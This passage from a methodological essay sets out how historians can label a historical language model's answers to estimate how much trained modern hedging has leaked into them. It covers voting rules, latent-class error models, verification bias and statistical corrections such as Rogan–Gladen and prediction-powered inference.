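This is good practical advice, though the evidence for it is indirect, since neither study gave the same readers the same passages in both formats. Comparison gives readers real prose to measure against, so they depend less on their memory of the period, but it does not make the task easy. In the intruder test, readers chose either the genuine passage or the fine-tuned model's answer 128 times, and 35% of those choices went to the model's answer.

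Neither study tested whether readers can recognise balance or trained hedging. In the 2025 study, readers looked for anachronism of any kind, and disclaimers about later discoveries did not lower the plausibility scores. In *Chronologic*, readers who preferred the less evasive answer in a pair might have chosen it for its vocabulary or facts.

### Who should do the labelling

Besides their knowledge of the period, historians need to know how chatbots hedge. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, paid freelancers to say whether recent non-fiction articles were human or machine-written. Four of them rarely used chatbots, or used them only for tasks other than writing. These four were close to guessing, catching 57% of the machine-written articles and wrongly flagging 52% of the human ones, though their average confidence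 was 4 out of 5.

Five others often used chatbots for writing. On the same articles, they caught 93% of the machine-written ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the human-written ones. Their majority vote was wrong on only one of all 300 articles, even though some of the machine-written ones had been paraphrased or otherwise disguised.

The inexperienced readers tended to attribute any neutral tone to AI, which caused many of their false alarms. A historian who had read about chatbots but seldom used one might likewise mistake balanced writing from the period for AI text.

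Experience with one chatbot may not carry over to another. One of the five experienced readers caught at least 87% of the articles by GPT-4o and Claude, but only 17% of those by o1-pro, a newer model at the time, because that reader relied too much on signs of informality. Talkie's training used Claude, so the readers should have practice with Claude's answers in particular.

This evidence all concerns modern journalism, so it does not establish that frequent chatbot users would recognise a hedge in Edwardian prose. The task is also different, because every answer from a historical model is machine-written. A reader who is good at spotting machine prose could flag every answer and be useless for measuring contamination.

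### A labelling protocol

What follows is a proposal based on these experiments, and no one has tested it on a historical model. It begins with a codebook, the written instructions that every reader follows:

| Question for the reader | Permitted answers |
|---|---|
| How does the answer treat the dispute? | Gives one side only; concedes a point, then decides; sets out both sides, then decides; sets out both sides without deciding; declines to answer |
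| Could a writer of this date, genre and position have treated it this way? | Yes; no; undecidable |
| Which words settled it for you, and why? | Marked words and a sentence of explanation |
| How confident are you? | 1 to 5 |

The codebook has separate questions for the form of an argument and its fit with the period, so that researchers can find the source of a disagreement. Two historians may agree that an answer sets out both sides without deciding, but disagree about whether a bishop in 1890 would have done so. The codebook leaves out whether modern training caused the hedging, because readers can't see that. The question about form has five possible answers, and readers might agree well on some and badly on others. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* recommends calculating kappa for each category as well as overall.

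The request for marked words and an explanation comes from Russell and colleagues, and it lets someone else check the reasoning. If the scholar who rejected Dickens had been labelling for a contamination study, a colleague could have looked up "brick-and-mortar" and corrected the label.

Readers use the label "undecidable" when the text supports both readings, as in Talkie's forecast about a second world war. Low confidence is different because it may only mean that the reader doesn't know much about the subject, such as tariffs, and a specialist can then look at the answer. Without an "undecidable" label, readers have to guess, and nobody can later tell their guesses from their judgements.

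When researchers score the detector, they should not drop the answers that historians could not decide. Suppose historians decide 160 of 200 answers, and the detector agrees with them on 144, or 90%. In the other 40, period balance and trained hedging look most alike. If the detector is right about only half of those, its accuracy on the full set is 82%. Researchers cannot observe the 82%, but they can at least report how many answers the 90% leaves out.

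Each answer should come with several dated passages on the same question, from the same genre and roughly the same decade. The researcher should choose them at random from all qualifying passages, since a fiery pamphlet as the only comparison would make any moderate answer look modern. Readers then count how many of the passages are less even-handed than the answer. This keeps the advantage of the intruder test without asking readers who wrote the text.

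The comparison is weak evidence about any single answer, because with four comparison passages, a genuine fifth passage from the same sources would be the most even-handed about one time in five. But if 40% of a model's answers were the most even-handed of the five, the model would be more balanced than writers of its period, whatever the cause.

The authentic passages and rewritten hedges used to test the detector can also be used to test the historians. The researcher should hide some of them among the model's answers, in the same layout and at similar lengths. The historians' false-alarm rate is the share of authentic passages they call out of place, and their miss rate is the share of rewritten hedges they accept. If a panel rejected 45% of the authentic passages, as the two scholars in Grigorian and Yaghoobian's experiment did, the researcher would have to find out why before using its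 judgments as gold labels. If a panel accepted most of the rewritten hedges, its labels would miss much of the disguised hedging.

Medical researchers add known cases for a similar reason. The protocol in *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* allowed archived and artificially prepared specimens when too few enrolled patients had an infection. The hidden items must be left out of any count of how common hedging is, because the researcher decided how many to include.

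Readers should not know which model wrote an answer, whether it was the base or the tuned version, or whether the detector flagged the answer. A reader who knows about the flag may look harder for a reason to agree with it. The answers should appear in random order, and no one should tell the readers how many hidden items there are. Blinding will be imperfect, since an answer that drifts off the question can reveal that it came from a base model.

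At least two people should label each answer independently. They can discuss their labels afterwards, but the researcher should keep the original ones, because the result depends on how the votes are combined.

### Reading the unflagged answers

To measure the detector's sensitivity, historians need to read some of the answers it did not flag. Most of the contamination may be in the flagged answers, but all the contaminated answers that the detector missed are among the unflagged ones. If historians confirmed 80 of 170 flagged answers as contaminated and read nothing else, the detector's sensitivity would appear to be 100%.

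Medical researchers call this verification bias. It is common in cancer screening, where doctors mostly order biopsies for patients who screened positive. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give a hypothetical example with 500 patients. Of the 100 who test positive, 75 have a biopsy, and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 who test negative, only 40 have a biopsy, and 5 of those have cancer.

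Among the patients who had biopsies, the test found 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%, and cleared 35 of the 60 healthy patients, a specificity of 58%. But the 40 cleared patients with biopsies represent all 400 cleared patients. Scaling up to all 500 patients gives about 67 cancers among those flagged and 50 among those cleared. The sensitivity is then 67 out of 117, or 57%, and the specificity is 91%. The test therefore misses many cancers but raises few false alarms, the opposite of what the uncorrected figures suggested.

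Checking a hedging detector also requires separate random samples of the flagged and unflagged answers. If historians choose the unflagged answers that look interesting, those answers no longer represent the rest.

All the answers should also go to the same kind of reader. A project short of money might give the flagged answers to historians and the unflagged ones to students. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that using a better reference test for positive results than for negative ones makes both sensitivity and specificity look too high. In this case, the students might overlook contaminated answers that weren't flagged.

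A small sample of unflagged answers is not enough. Take the earlier example of 1,000 answers, where the detector flags 170, of which 80 are contaminated, and misses 20 among the other 830. Suppose historians read all 170 flagged answers and a random tenth of the rest, which is 83. Each contaminated answer they find among the 83 then stands for ten:

| Contaminated answers found among the 83 | Implied misses among all 830 | Implied sensitivity |
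|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 89% |
| 2 | 20 | 80% |
| 4 | 40 | 67% |

The true sensitivity is 80%, but the historians have about a 12% chance of finding no misses and concluding that the detector is perfect. If they read half of the unflagged answers instead, they would expect to find ten misses, and one more or one fewer would change the estimate by only about two percentage points.

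This has affected real studies. Cronin and Vickers discuss a test for cervical cancer in 435 women, of whom 122 had the definitive examination. After correction, the test's published sensitivity was 100%, because it had missed no cancers among the women examined. They calculate that a single missed case would have reduced the sensitivity to 70%.

### How many labels

The number of labels depends on how precise the answer has to be. *A simple nomogram for sample size for estimating sensitivity and specificity* gives a standard formula. To estimate a specificity Sp to within L on either side, with 95% confidence, a researcher needs this many uncontaminated items:

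n = 1.96² × Sp × (1 − Sp) / L²

Estimating a specificity of 0.90 with a margin of three points requires 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0009, or about 384, clean answers. If a fifth of the model's answers are contaminated, a random sample would need about 480 answers to include that many clean ones. If readers also find 15% of the answers undecidable, the sample would need about 565.

Sensitivity usually takes more work to estimate because contaminated answers may be rare. *G6PD testing in support of treatment and elimination of malaria*, which concerns tests for an inherited enzyme deficiency, includes a table showing that 264 positive cases are needed to estimate a sensitivity of 80% with a confidence interval ten points wide. If 10% of a model's answers are contaminated, historians would have to label 2,640 random answers to find 264 contaminated ones. This would take 440 hours if two historians read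 each answer for five minutes. Rewritten hedges take far less work to produce but risk spectrum bias.

A perfect result on a small sample can be misleading. A detector that raises no false alarms on 100 uncontaminated items could still have a false-alarm rate of about 3%, because a detector with that rate would raise none on 100 items about 5% of the time (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05). The same applies to misses. If historians read 100 of the 830 unflagged answers and find no trained hedging, up to about 3% of the 830 could still be contaminated. That is 25 answers, more than the 20 the detector actually missed in the example.

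These calculations assume that the items are independent. Ten passages by one essayist tend to share his habits, and ten answers to the same prompt tend to share a structure, so neither set counts as ten independent items. If the 384 clean items came from only 40 authors, the true margin of error would probably be wider than three points.

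## When historians disagree or share a mistake

Suppose three historians read a model's answer on whether clergymen should take part in politics, and one decides that no parish clergyman of 1890 would have treated the question that way. The other two see nothing odd in it. The researcher should find out why they disagree before choosing a gold label.

The dissenter may have carelessly missed the last sentence. Or the codebook may be unclear. Its question is whether "a writer of this date, genre and position" could have treated the dispute this way, and she may have taken that to mean a typical clergyman, while the others took it to mean any clergyman at all. Or all three may have read carefully and understood the question the same way, but disagree about what clergymen wrote because she knows parish magazines and the others know bishops' sermons.

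Disagreement between historians is noise only when it comes from carelessness or an unclear codebook. To detect carelessness, the researcher can ask each historian to judge some of the same answers again a few weeks later, since the same slip is unlikely to recur. A clearer codebook should reduce the disagreements caused by its wording. If a disagreement remains after both steps, and each side can give reasons, it is probably a real dispute about the period.

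Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, similarly separates errors, such as slips of attention, from plausible differences that arise because an item is ambiguous, the reader is unsure or several labels are correct. She cites Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, who studied judgments of whether one sentence follows from another and found plausible variation in at least 20% of the data. But she says it is still hard to tell errors from meaningful variation.

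Experts probably have many real disagreements about historical plausibility. Those in the 2025 study agreed only 79.4% of the time, even after practice and discussion. Underwood and colleagues conclude that the line between plausible and anachronistic is "not a sharply marked boundary", even for specialists.

### How the voting rule sets the rate

Suppose three historians label the same 100 answers, voting for contamination when they think the hedging is out of place in the period. Twenty answers get three votes, 15 get two, 25 get one and 40 get none. The contamination rate is 20% if the researcher requires unanimity, 35% by majority and 60% if one vote is enough. The mean share of votes for contamination is 38% (115 of 300).

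Real data can vary as much. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, give the verdicts of three experienced readers on chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills. The readers were looking for thickening of the lining around the lungs. All three saw it in 34 men, exactly two saw it in 42 men, and only one saw it in 103 men.

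The table below applies four voting rules to both sets of labels. The last column is calculated for a true contamination rate of 10% and historians who err independently and are right 90% of the time about both contaminated and clean answers.

| Rule | The 100 answers | The X-rays | Expected when the true rate is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 20% | 2.0% | 7.4% |
| Majority | 35% | 4.5% | 12.2% |
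| At least one vote | 60% | 10.6% | 34.4% |
| Mean share of votes | 38% | 5.7% | 18.0% |

In the last column, the historians are equally good in every row, but the rate ranges from 7% to 34% depending on how many votes are needed to count an answer as contaminated. If the vote must be unanimous, a contaminated answer is lost whenever one historian misses it. If a single vote is enough, any historian's false alarm counts a clean answer as contaminated, and there are nine times as many clean answers as contaminated ones.

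The majority comes closest here, but it can also outvote the one person who knows the subject. Walter and Irwig point out that an observer who often disagrees with the majority isn't necessarily less accurate, and may be using different criteria. Letting a senior historian settle every split vote can also introduce bias. Walter and Irwig note that it is tempting to assume a senior clinician always makes the right diagnosis, and that this biases the error rates of everyone compared with him.

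### Estimating each historian's errors

A vote from a historian who is usually right should count for more, but nobody can tell who is usually right without knowing the correct labels. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, proposed a method for handling this problem in medical records, where several observers may classify a patient and the true answer is unavailable. In one of their examples, five anaesthetists rated patients' fitness for surgery.

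Applied to hedging, the method works like this:

1. Give each answer a provisional probability of being contaminated, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat those probabilities as correct, and use them to estimate the overall rate and each historian's sensitivity and specificity. An answer with a probability of 0.7 counts as seven tenths of a contaminated answer and three tenths of a clean one.
3. Use the estimated rate and error rates to recalculate the probability for each answer.
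4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

Step 3 uses Bayes' rule. Let p be the current estimate of the rate. For each answer, the researcher calculates

C = p × (probability of these votes if the answer is contaminated)

N = (1 − p) × (probability of these votes if the answer is clean)

and the new probability of contamination is C / (C + N).

For example, suppose p is 30%. Historians A and B each have a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, while C has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 70%. If A and B flag an answer and C does not, the probability that it is contaminated is 0.0972 / (0.0972 + 0.0049), or 95%. If A and C flag it and B does not, the probability is 0.0162 / (0.0162 + 0.0189), or 46%. A majority rule would treat these two cases identically, because each has two votes out of three.

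In the 100-answer example, if the votes are spread evenly over the three historians, the method settles on a rate of about 32%. It estimates that each historian catches 85% of contaminated answers and wrongly flags 16% of clean ones. The probabilities for individual answers are:

| Votes | Answers | Probability of contamination | Expected contaminated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 20 | 99% | 19.7 |
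| Two | 15 | 70% | 10.5 |
| One | 25 | 8% | 1.9 |
| None | 40 | under 1% | 0.1 |

Walter and Irwig applied the same kind of model to the X-rays and estimated 5.4%, compared with 4.5% by majority vote. The model's estimated miss rates for the three readers were 24%, 36% and 25%, all higher than the 15%, 25% and 16% calculated from the majority vote. The 5.4% has a standard error of 2.3 points, so it is imprecise even with 1,692 men.

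This method needs at least three historians. With three, the unknowns are the contamination rate and two error rates per historian, seven in all. Three historians can vote in eight ways, and the eight counts add up to a known total, so seven of them are independent. Two historians give only three independent counts for five unknowns.

### Why historians may share a mistake

Dawid and Skene's model assumes that the historians' errors are independent given the true label. If an answer is clean, one historian wrongly flagging it should not make another more likely to do the same. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) calls this the key assumption. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) says the model simplifies reality but has been widely relied on for combining labels since it appeared.

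Historians trained on the same canon could easily break this assumption. Someone who learned about Victorian argument mainly from Carlyle, Ruskin and the great parliamentary speeches may expect a Victorian to take a side. Far fewer people have read the period's encyclopaedias and trade journals all the way through. If all three historians expect writers to be more decided than they were, they will tend to reject the same genuine examples of period balance.

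Suppose 6 of the 20 answers with three votes are period balance that all three historians misjudged for this reason. The method still gives each of them a 99% probability of contamination, because it treats agreement as evidence of accuracy. The estimated rate is then about six points too high, and no one can detect the error from the votes.

Walter and Irwig make the same point about clinicians, who tend to misclassify the same patients in similar ways when they have similar training. Torrance (1994), in *Latent Class Analysis of Diagnostic Tests*, simulated the effect of shared errors with three or four observers. When the true rate was below 50%, shared errors usually made the estimate too high. The observers who shared errors looked more accurate than they were, and any independent observer looked less accurate. Torrance considers the method most dangerous when the true rate is low and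 false alarms are common, which could well be true of hedging.

This complicates the remedy of recruiting historians with different backgrounds. If two literary scholars and a legal historian label the answers, and the two scholars share a mistake, the method may rate the legal historian as the unreliable one. Walter and Irwig's X-ray example shows how hard this is to diagnose. The second reader had the highest estimated error rates, but Walter and Irwig say he may have been less accurate or may have used a different approach. They add that the results would also fit shared errors by the other two readers.

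Historians can also all miss the same contamination. Underwood and colleagues give the example of "primary driver", a modern phrase in an answer about blood flow. Neither word would alert a reader, and in *Chronologic* they write that they can't expect human readers or language-model judges to catch and explain all such differences. If every historian on a panel passes the same disguised hedge, the method will classify it as clean with high confidence.

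Errors can also coincide without any shared training, simply because some answers are hard. A model called GLAD, which *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes, allows for this by estimating the difficulty of each item as well as the ability of each labeller. The probability of a correct label is

1 / (1 + e^(−αβ))

where α is the labeller's ability and β is how easy the item is. For a very hard item β is near zero, and even an able historian is right only about half the time. This helps when difficulty makes historians disagree. It doesn't help when they are all wrong in the same direction, because their votes then look the same as votes on an easy item.

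A fourth historian makes the independence assumption testable, because there are then 15 independent counts for nine unknowns. If the model fits the counts badly, something is wrong with it. But Walter and Irwig warn that the test may fail to detect shared errors, and that a bad fit can have causes other than shared errors.

The authentic passages hidden among the answers are a more direct check, because their labels don't depend on anyone's vote. Suppose each of three historians wrongly rejects 10 of 100 authentic passages. If their errors were independent, the expected number of passages rejected by all three would be 0.1. If all three reject the same five, they share a mistake, and reading those five passages may show what it is.

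### Keeping the disagreement

Some researchers think it is a mistake to search for a single label. Plank argues that majority voting and Dawid and Skene's method both try to "resolve" variation that researchers should often preserve, because by definition they allow only one label per item. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) objects that collapsing the votes into one label forces a model trained on that label to express false confidence about ambiguous cases. Researchers do not use the term "disagreement" consistently, however. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) notes that some who write about it consider it informative, while others treat it mainly as noise.

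The best argument for a single label is that contamination is a fact about where an answer's hedging came from. If post-training produced the hedge, two historians who disagree about it can't both be right, however good their reasons. A split vote then reflects ignorance, and the researcher has to work out which side is more likely to be correct. Dawid and Skene's method expresses this as a probability, which is 70% for an answer with two votes.

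Historians judge whether a writer of the period could have treated a question the way a passage does; they don't observe where the hedging came from. More than one judgment can be defensible. If a specialist in sermons accepts a passage and a specialist in pamphlets rejects it, both may be right about the writing they know. A majority label would hide their most useful finding, that the passage suits one genre and not the other.

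For this task, both arguments seem right, but about different questions. Estimating a contamination rate requires a definite class for each answer, or at least a probability that the answer belongs to that class, and the mean share of votes provides neither. In the calculation where historians were right 90% of the time, the mean share of votes for contamination was 18% when the true rate was 10%, because the mean included the historians' mistaken votes. But the distribution of votes is more informative than the winning label for judging how well an answer fits its period.

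The distribution can also change which detector looks better. Suppose two of three historians flag an answer. One detector gives it a 65% probability of being contaminated, and another gives it 99%. Against the majority label, the second detector looks better. Plank recommends also scoring against the full distribution, for example with cross-entropy, which penalises a detector for giving a low probability to a label that people chose. Here that is

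−(2/3 × ln q + 1/3 × ln(1 − q))

where q is the detector's probability. The first detector scores 0.64 and the second 1.54, and lower is better. The second was too confident about an answer that divided the historians.

However, three votes give a poor estimate of how historians' judgements are distributed. If two of three historians flag an answer, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all comparable historians who would flag it runs from 9% to 99%. A researcher could not safely use a language model to supply the missing votes either, because *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) summarises research that found models' label distributions align only partly with human disagreement.

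Dropping the answers that historians dispute is also a poor compromise. Plank says that this wastes data and can make a trained model perform worse. She urges researchers to release each labeller's labels instead. Readers could then apply Dawid and Skene's method, study the disagreements, or report the rate under several voting rules.

### What faulty gold labels do to a good detector

Mistakes in the gold labels also affect how good the detector appears. Suppose a detector is perfect and the true rate is 10%. One historian labels 1,000 answers, and is right about 90% of the contaminated answers and 90% of the clean ones:

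| | Historian labels it contaminated | Historian labels it clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector flags it (all contaminated) | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Detector does not flag it (all clean) | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |

The historian labelled 180 answers as contaminated, and the detector flagged only 90 of these. The other 90 are clean answers that the historian mislabelled, so the detector's sensitivity appears to be 50% even though it made no mistakes. Its apparent specificity is hardly affected, at 810 of 820, or 99%.

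The rarer contamination is, the more this error lowers the detector's apparent sensitivity. With the same historian, a perfect detector appears to have a sensitivity of 90% when the true contamination rate is 50%, 79% when it is 30%, and only 16% when it is 2%. A developer who reduced hedging could therefore see the detector's measured sensitivity fall sharply, even though neither the detector nor the historian had changed.

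*Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) describes this bias in medicine. If researchers ignore the false positives of a standard test, they overestimate how many cases a new test misses. In one of the paper's examples, researchers treat a physician's diagnosis as correct, which makes computer diagnosis look worse than it is.

Using more historians helps if their errors are independent. If three historians are each right 90% of the time and the majority decides each label, the perfect detector's apparent sensitivity rises from 50% to 79%. If all three make the same errors, it stays at 50%.

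Faulty labels can also make a detector look better than it is. A detector that makes exactly the same mistakes as the historian in the table would miss 10 contaminated answers and wrongly flag 90 clean ones, but its measured sensitivity and specificity would both be 100%. A classifier trained on that historian's labels could score nearly as well. So a high score against historians' labels may mean that the detector is accurate, or that it reproduces their misconceptions.

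### Estimating errors without a perfect standard

Hui and Walter showed that researchers can estimate the error rates of two imperfect tests without treating either as correct. They need to apply both tests to two populations, and three conditions must hold:

- The true rate differs between the populations.
- Each test has the same sensitivity and specificity in both populations.
- The two tests make independent errors once the true state is given.

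Each population then provides three independent counts, which gives six counts for six unknowns. The unknowns are the two true rates and two error rates for each test. The equations also have a second solution in which contaminated and clean are swapped, so the researcher must also assume that at least one test is better than guessing.

Hui and Walter tried this on two skin tests for tuberculosis, the Mantoux and the Tine, using 555 people from a school district in the southern United States and 1,322 people from a study at a Missouri sanatorium. They estimated that 2.7% of the first group and 71.7% of the second had the disease, and that the Mantoux missed 3.4% of cases and the Tine missed 3.1%. Among 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by laboratory culture, the Mantoux missed 3.0% and the Tine missed 3.3%.

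The agreement is close, but those patients came from the same sanatorium study as the second population, and the comparison did not include the false-alarm rates. Hui and Walter say that independent errors are a reasonable assumption for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test, but two skin tests on the arm do not clearly qualify.

For hedging, the two tests could be the detector and a historian, and the two populations could be answers about today's controversies and about disputes that have died out. The true rates would probably differ if a modern judge had trained the model to hedge mainly on today's controversies. But the detector's specificity may differ too, because it depends on how much period balance each population contains.

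Independence is even more doubtful, because the historian and the detector both rely on the same prose and may both mistake an encyclopaedia's even-handedness for a chatbot's. According to Walter and Irwig, later work by Vacek found that when two tests share errors, this method generally overstates the accuracy of both, and the estimated rate can be too high or too low. It would be better to pair the historian with a test that doesn't depend on how the prose reads, such as one that measures how much more probable the answer became after post-training. That pairing might come closer to Hui and Walter's X-ray and blood test, but the new test would first need checking on answers of known origin.

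## Correcting the rate with a labelled sample

A researcher can use labelled texts to correct the apparent rate by at least three methods. In the 1,000-answer example, where the detector flags 17% of answers and the true rate is 10%, all three methods give 10%. But they need different kinds of labels and fail in different circumstances.

### Rogan and Gladen's formula

In 1978 Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for medical screening that needs only the apparent rate, the sensitivity and the specificity. It solves the earlier formula for the true rate, by subtracting the false-alarm rate (1 − Sp) from q and dividing by Youden's J:

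p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

In the example, that is (0.17 − 0.10) / 0.70 = 0.10.

The error rates have to come from somewhere. Suppose the researcher runs the detector on 100 chatbot hedges rewritten in period style, of which it flags 80, and on 200 passages printed before the cutoff, of which it flags 20. These give a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, but another 300 texts would have given slightly different figures. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give the variance of the corrected rate, which includes the uncertainty from all three samples:

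Var(p) = [q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/n₀ + p² × Se(1 − Se)/n₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

Here n is the number of answers from the model, n₀ the number of texts known to be uncontaminated, and n₁ the number known to be contaminated. In the example, the three terms in the square brackets are very unequal:

| Source of uncertainty | Size of the term | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent rate, from 1,000 answers | 0.000141 | 27% |
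| Specificity, from 200 period passages | 0.000365 | 70% |
| Sensitivity, from 100 rewritten hedges | 0.000016 | 3% |

Dividing the total by 0.70² gives a standard error of 3.3 percentage points and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4% to 16%. The uncorrected interval, about 15% to 19%, is narrower but excludes the true rate. Collecting more answers would narrow it further without removing the bias.

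More answers would not narrow the corrected interval much either. If the model answered 10,000 questions instead of 1,000, the margin of error would fall only from 6.4 points to 5.6. Using 1,000 period passages instead of 200 would reduce it to 4.2 points. Lee and colleagues derive a rule for dividing a fixed number of labels between the two kinds of text. The rule assumes that the detector is quite accurate, and for this example it gives about 3.5 uncontaminated texts for every contaminated one.

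Edwards and colleagues show with real data how much a few false positives can matter. In a survey in East Africa, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. The estimate of the test's specificity came from another study that included only 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive. The corrected rate is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the data are consistent with a true rate anywhere from zero to about 10%. If that one person had tested negative, the corrected rate would have been 5.7%.

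The formula can also give a negative rate. If a detector with the same error rates flags only 7% of a model's answers, the corrected rate is (0.07 − 0.10) / 0.70, or about −4%, because the detector flagged fewer answers than expected from mistakes alone. This can easily happen by chance when contamination is rare. It can also mean that the specificity is wrong for this model, perhaps because the period passages were harder to classify than the model's answers.

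Researchers often report a negative estimate as zero, which is reasonable for one model but makes an average across models too high. Suppose a researcher checks many uncontaminated models, each with its own 300 labelled texts. About half of the estimates will be below zero, and replacing those with zero raises the average to about 1.3%. It is better to average the original estimates.

The interval also needs care when the estimated rate is near zero. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that Rogan and Gladen's interval performs poorly because it relies on a normal approximation. Lee and colleagues use an adjusted version that adds a few imaginary successes and failures to each count. In the example, the adjusted interval runs from 3% to 16%, which differs little from the unadjusted one.

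### Labelling part of each group

The second method uses historians' labels for the model's own answers. The researcher draws a random sample from the flagged answers and another from the unflagged ones, and historians label both. Suppose they read 85 of the 170 flagged answers and find 40 contaminated (47%), then read 83 of the 830 unflagged answers and find 2 contaminated (2.4%). The estimated rate weights each share by the size of its group:

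0.17 × 40/85 + 0.83 × 2/83 = 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.10

The researcher doesn't need to know the sensitivity or specificity, and the hedges are the model's own, so they can't be more obvious than the real ones. The usual approximation gives an interval of about 7% to 13%, which is narrower than the first method's and uses 168 labels instead of 300. However, historians have to supply every label.

That interval is too optimistic, because a fifth of the estimate comes from two answers. Each adds one percentage point, so the estimate would be 8% with no such answers and 12% with four. An exact 95% interval for 2 out of 83 runs from 0.3% to 8.4%, so the detector may have missed from 2 to 70 contaminated answers among the 830. With 70 misses, the overall rate would be 15%.

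Historians' mistakes also matter most among the unflagged answers. If they wrongly call one clean answer in twenty contaminated, they will find about four false cases among the 81 clean unflagged answers in the sample, adding four points to an estimate that should be 10%. A second historian should check every unflagged answer that the first calls contaminated. Equal effort should go into checking some that the first passed, because otherwise the corrections can only lower the estimate.

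### Subtracting the detector's average error

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for cases where a machine has labelled a lot of data and people have labelled a little. The corrected rate is the detector's rate minus its average error on a random sample labelled by people.

Suppose the model answers 200 more questions from the same list, and both the historians and the detector label the answers. The detector wrongly flags 18 answers and misses 4 contaminated ones, so it flags 14 too many, an average error of 14/200, or 7 percentage points. Subtracting this from 17% gives a corrected rate of 10%.

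On average, the corrected rate is right however bad the detector is, because the labelled sample measures the detector's bias. If a detector flags every answer but historians find contamination in 10% of the labelled sample, the detector's rate is 90 points too high on that sample. Subtracting 90 points from its overall rate of 100% gives a corrected rate of 10%, which comes entirely from the historians' labels.

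A poor detector can make the result less precise than the labels would be on their own. The margin of error is

1.96 × √(variance of the errors / 200 + variance of the flags / 1,000)

where an error is +1 for a false alarm, −1 for a miss and 0 for a correct label. In the example the margin is 5.1 points. But if the researcher ignored the detector and simply used the share of the 200 answers that the historians labelled contaminated, the margin would be only 4.2 points. Contamination is rare enough here that the detector's errors vary more than the labels themselves do.

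A later version, PPI++, avoids this by giving the detector an adjustable weight λ:

corrected rate = rate in the labelled sample + λ × (detector's rate on the 1,000 answers − detector's rate on the labelled sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the detector. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the weight that makes the estimate most precise. In the example, λ is 0.37 and the margin falls to 3.6 points.

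The next table compares margins of error, in percentage points, for three invented detectors. In each case, the true rate is 10%, the historians have labelled 200 random answers, and only the detector has labelled another 1,000.

| Detector | Rogan–Gladen | Original method | PPI++ | Labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | no estimate | 8.7 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Sensitivity 80%, specificity 90% | 7.0 | 5.1 | 3.6 | 4.2 |
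| Sensitivity 95%, specificity 98% | 3.1 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 4.2 |

Even a good detector saves less labelling than one might expect. The middle detector saves roughly 70 labels, since going from 4.2 points to 3.6 by labelling alone would take about that many more.

Simple random sampling wastes some of the historians' time, because most of the answers they read are obviously clean. Design-based supervised learning, the method in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023), lets the researcher choose some answers for labelling more often than others. It divides each error by the probability of selecting that answer. The researcher must know these probabilities, and none can be zero.

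The two-group sample fits this rule. Historians read half of the flagged answers and a tenth of the unflagged ones, so each false alarm they find counts as two and each miss counts as ten. The detector flagged 170 answers, and the historians found 45 false alarms and 2 misses. The corrected count is 170 − 45 × 2 + 2 × 10 = 100, or 10% of the 1,000 answers, which matches the earlier two-group estimate.

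The full method can also use other information, such as an answer's topic or length, to predict the labels before correcting the predictions. For example, it can estimate how contamination varies with the age of a controversy without treating the detector's labels as correct. This is probably the most useful application for a historian, because errors that differ between topics could hide or exaggerate that variation.

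Egami and colleagues tested this correction on existing collections of labelled text, using a language model as the detector and repeatedly drawing samples of 100 expert labels. On a misinformation task, where the language model was right 77.6% of the time, the uncorrected rate was off by about 9 points, and 95% intervals based on it contained the true rate only 0.6% of the time. After correction, the bias was close to zero and the intervals contained the true rate 96.2% of the time. The typical error was 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the expert labels alone. On a toxicity task, where the language model was right only 56.6% of the time, the corrected estimates were also unbiased, but their typical error was 4.9 points, hardly better than using the expert labels alone.

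### Corrections for language-model judges

Lee and colleagues recommend Rogan and Gladen's formula for language models that judge other models' answers. They tested it on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. They treated the votes as correct, used GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, and estimated how often each of six models won. The correction brought the bias close to zero for all six, and the 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time. But the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide on average.

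Lee and colleagues also ask when a judge is worth using, since the human labels needed to correct it could be used alone to estimate the rate. On Chatbot Arena, none of the seven judges they examined was accurate enough for Rogan and Gladen's formula to beat human labels alone, even with unlimited machine labels. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark. If the contamination rate is 10%, a hedging detector would have to be right about 93% of the time on both contaminated and clean answers to meet their condition. The detector in the 1,000-answer example falls well short. The comparison assumes that every label costs the same, but texts of known origin are much cheaper than historians' labels.

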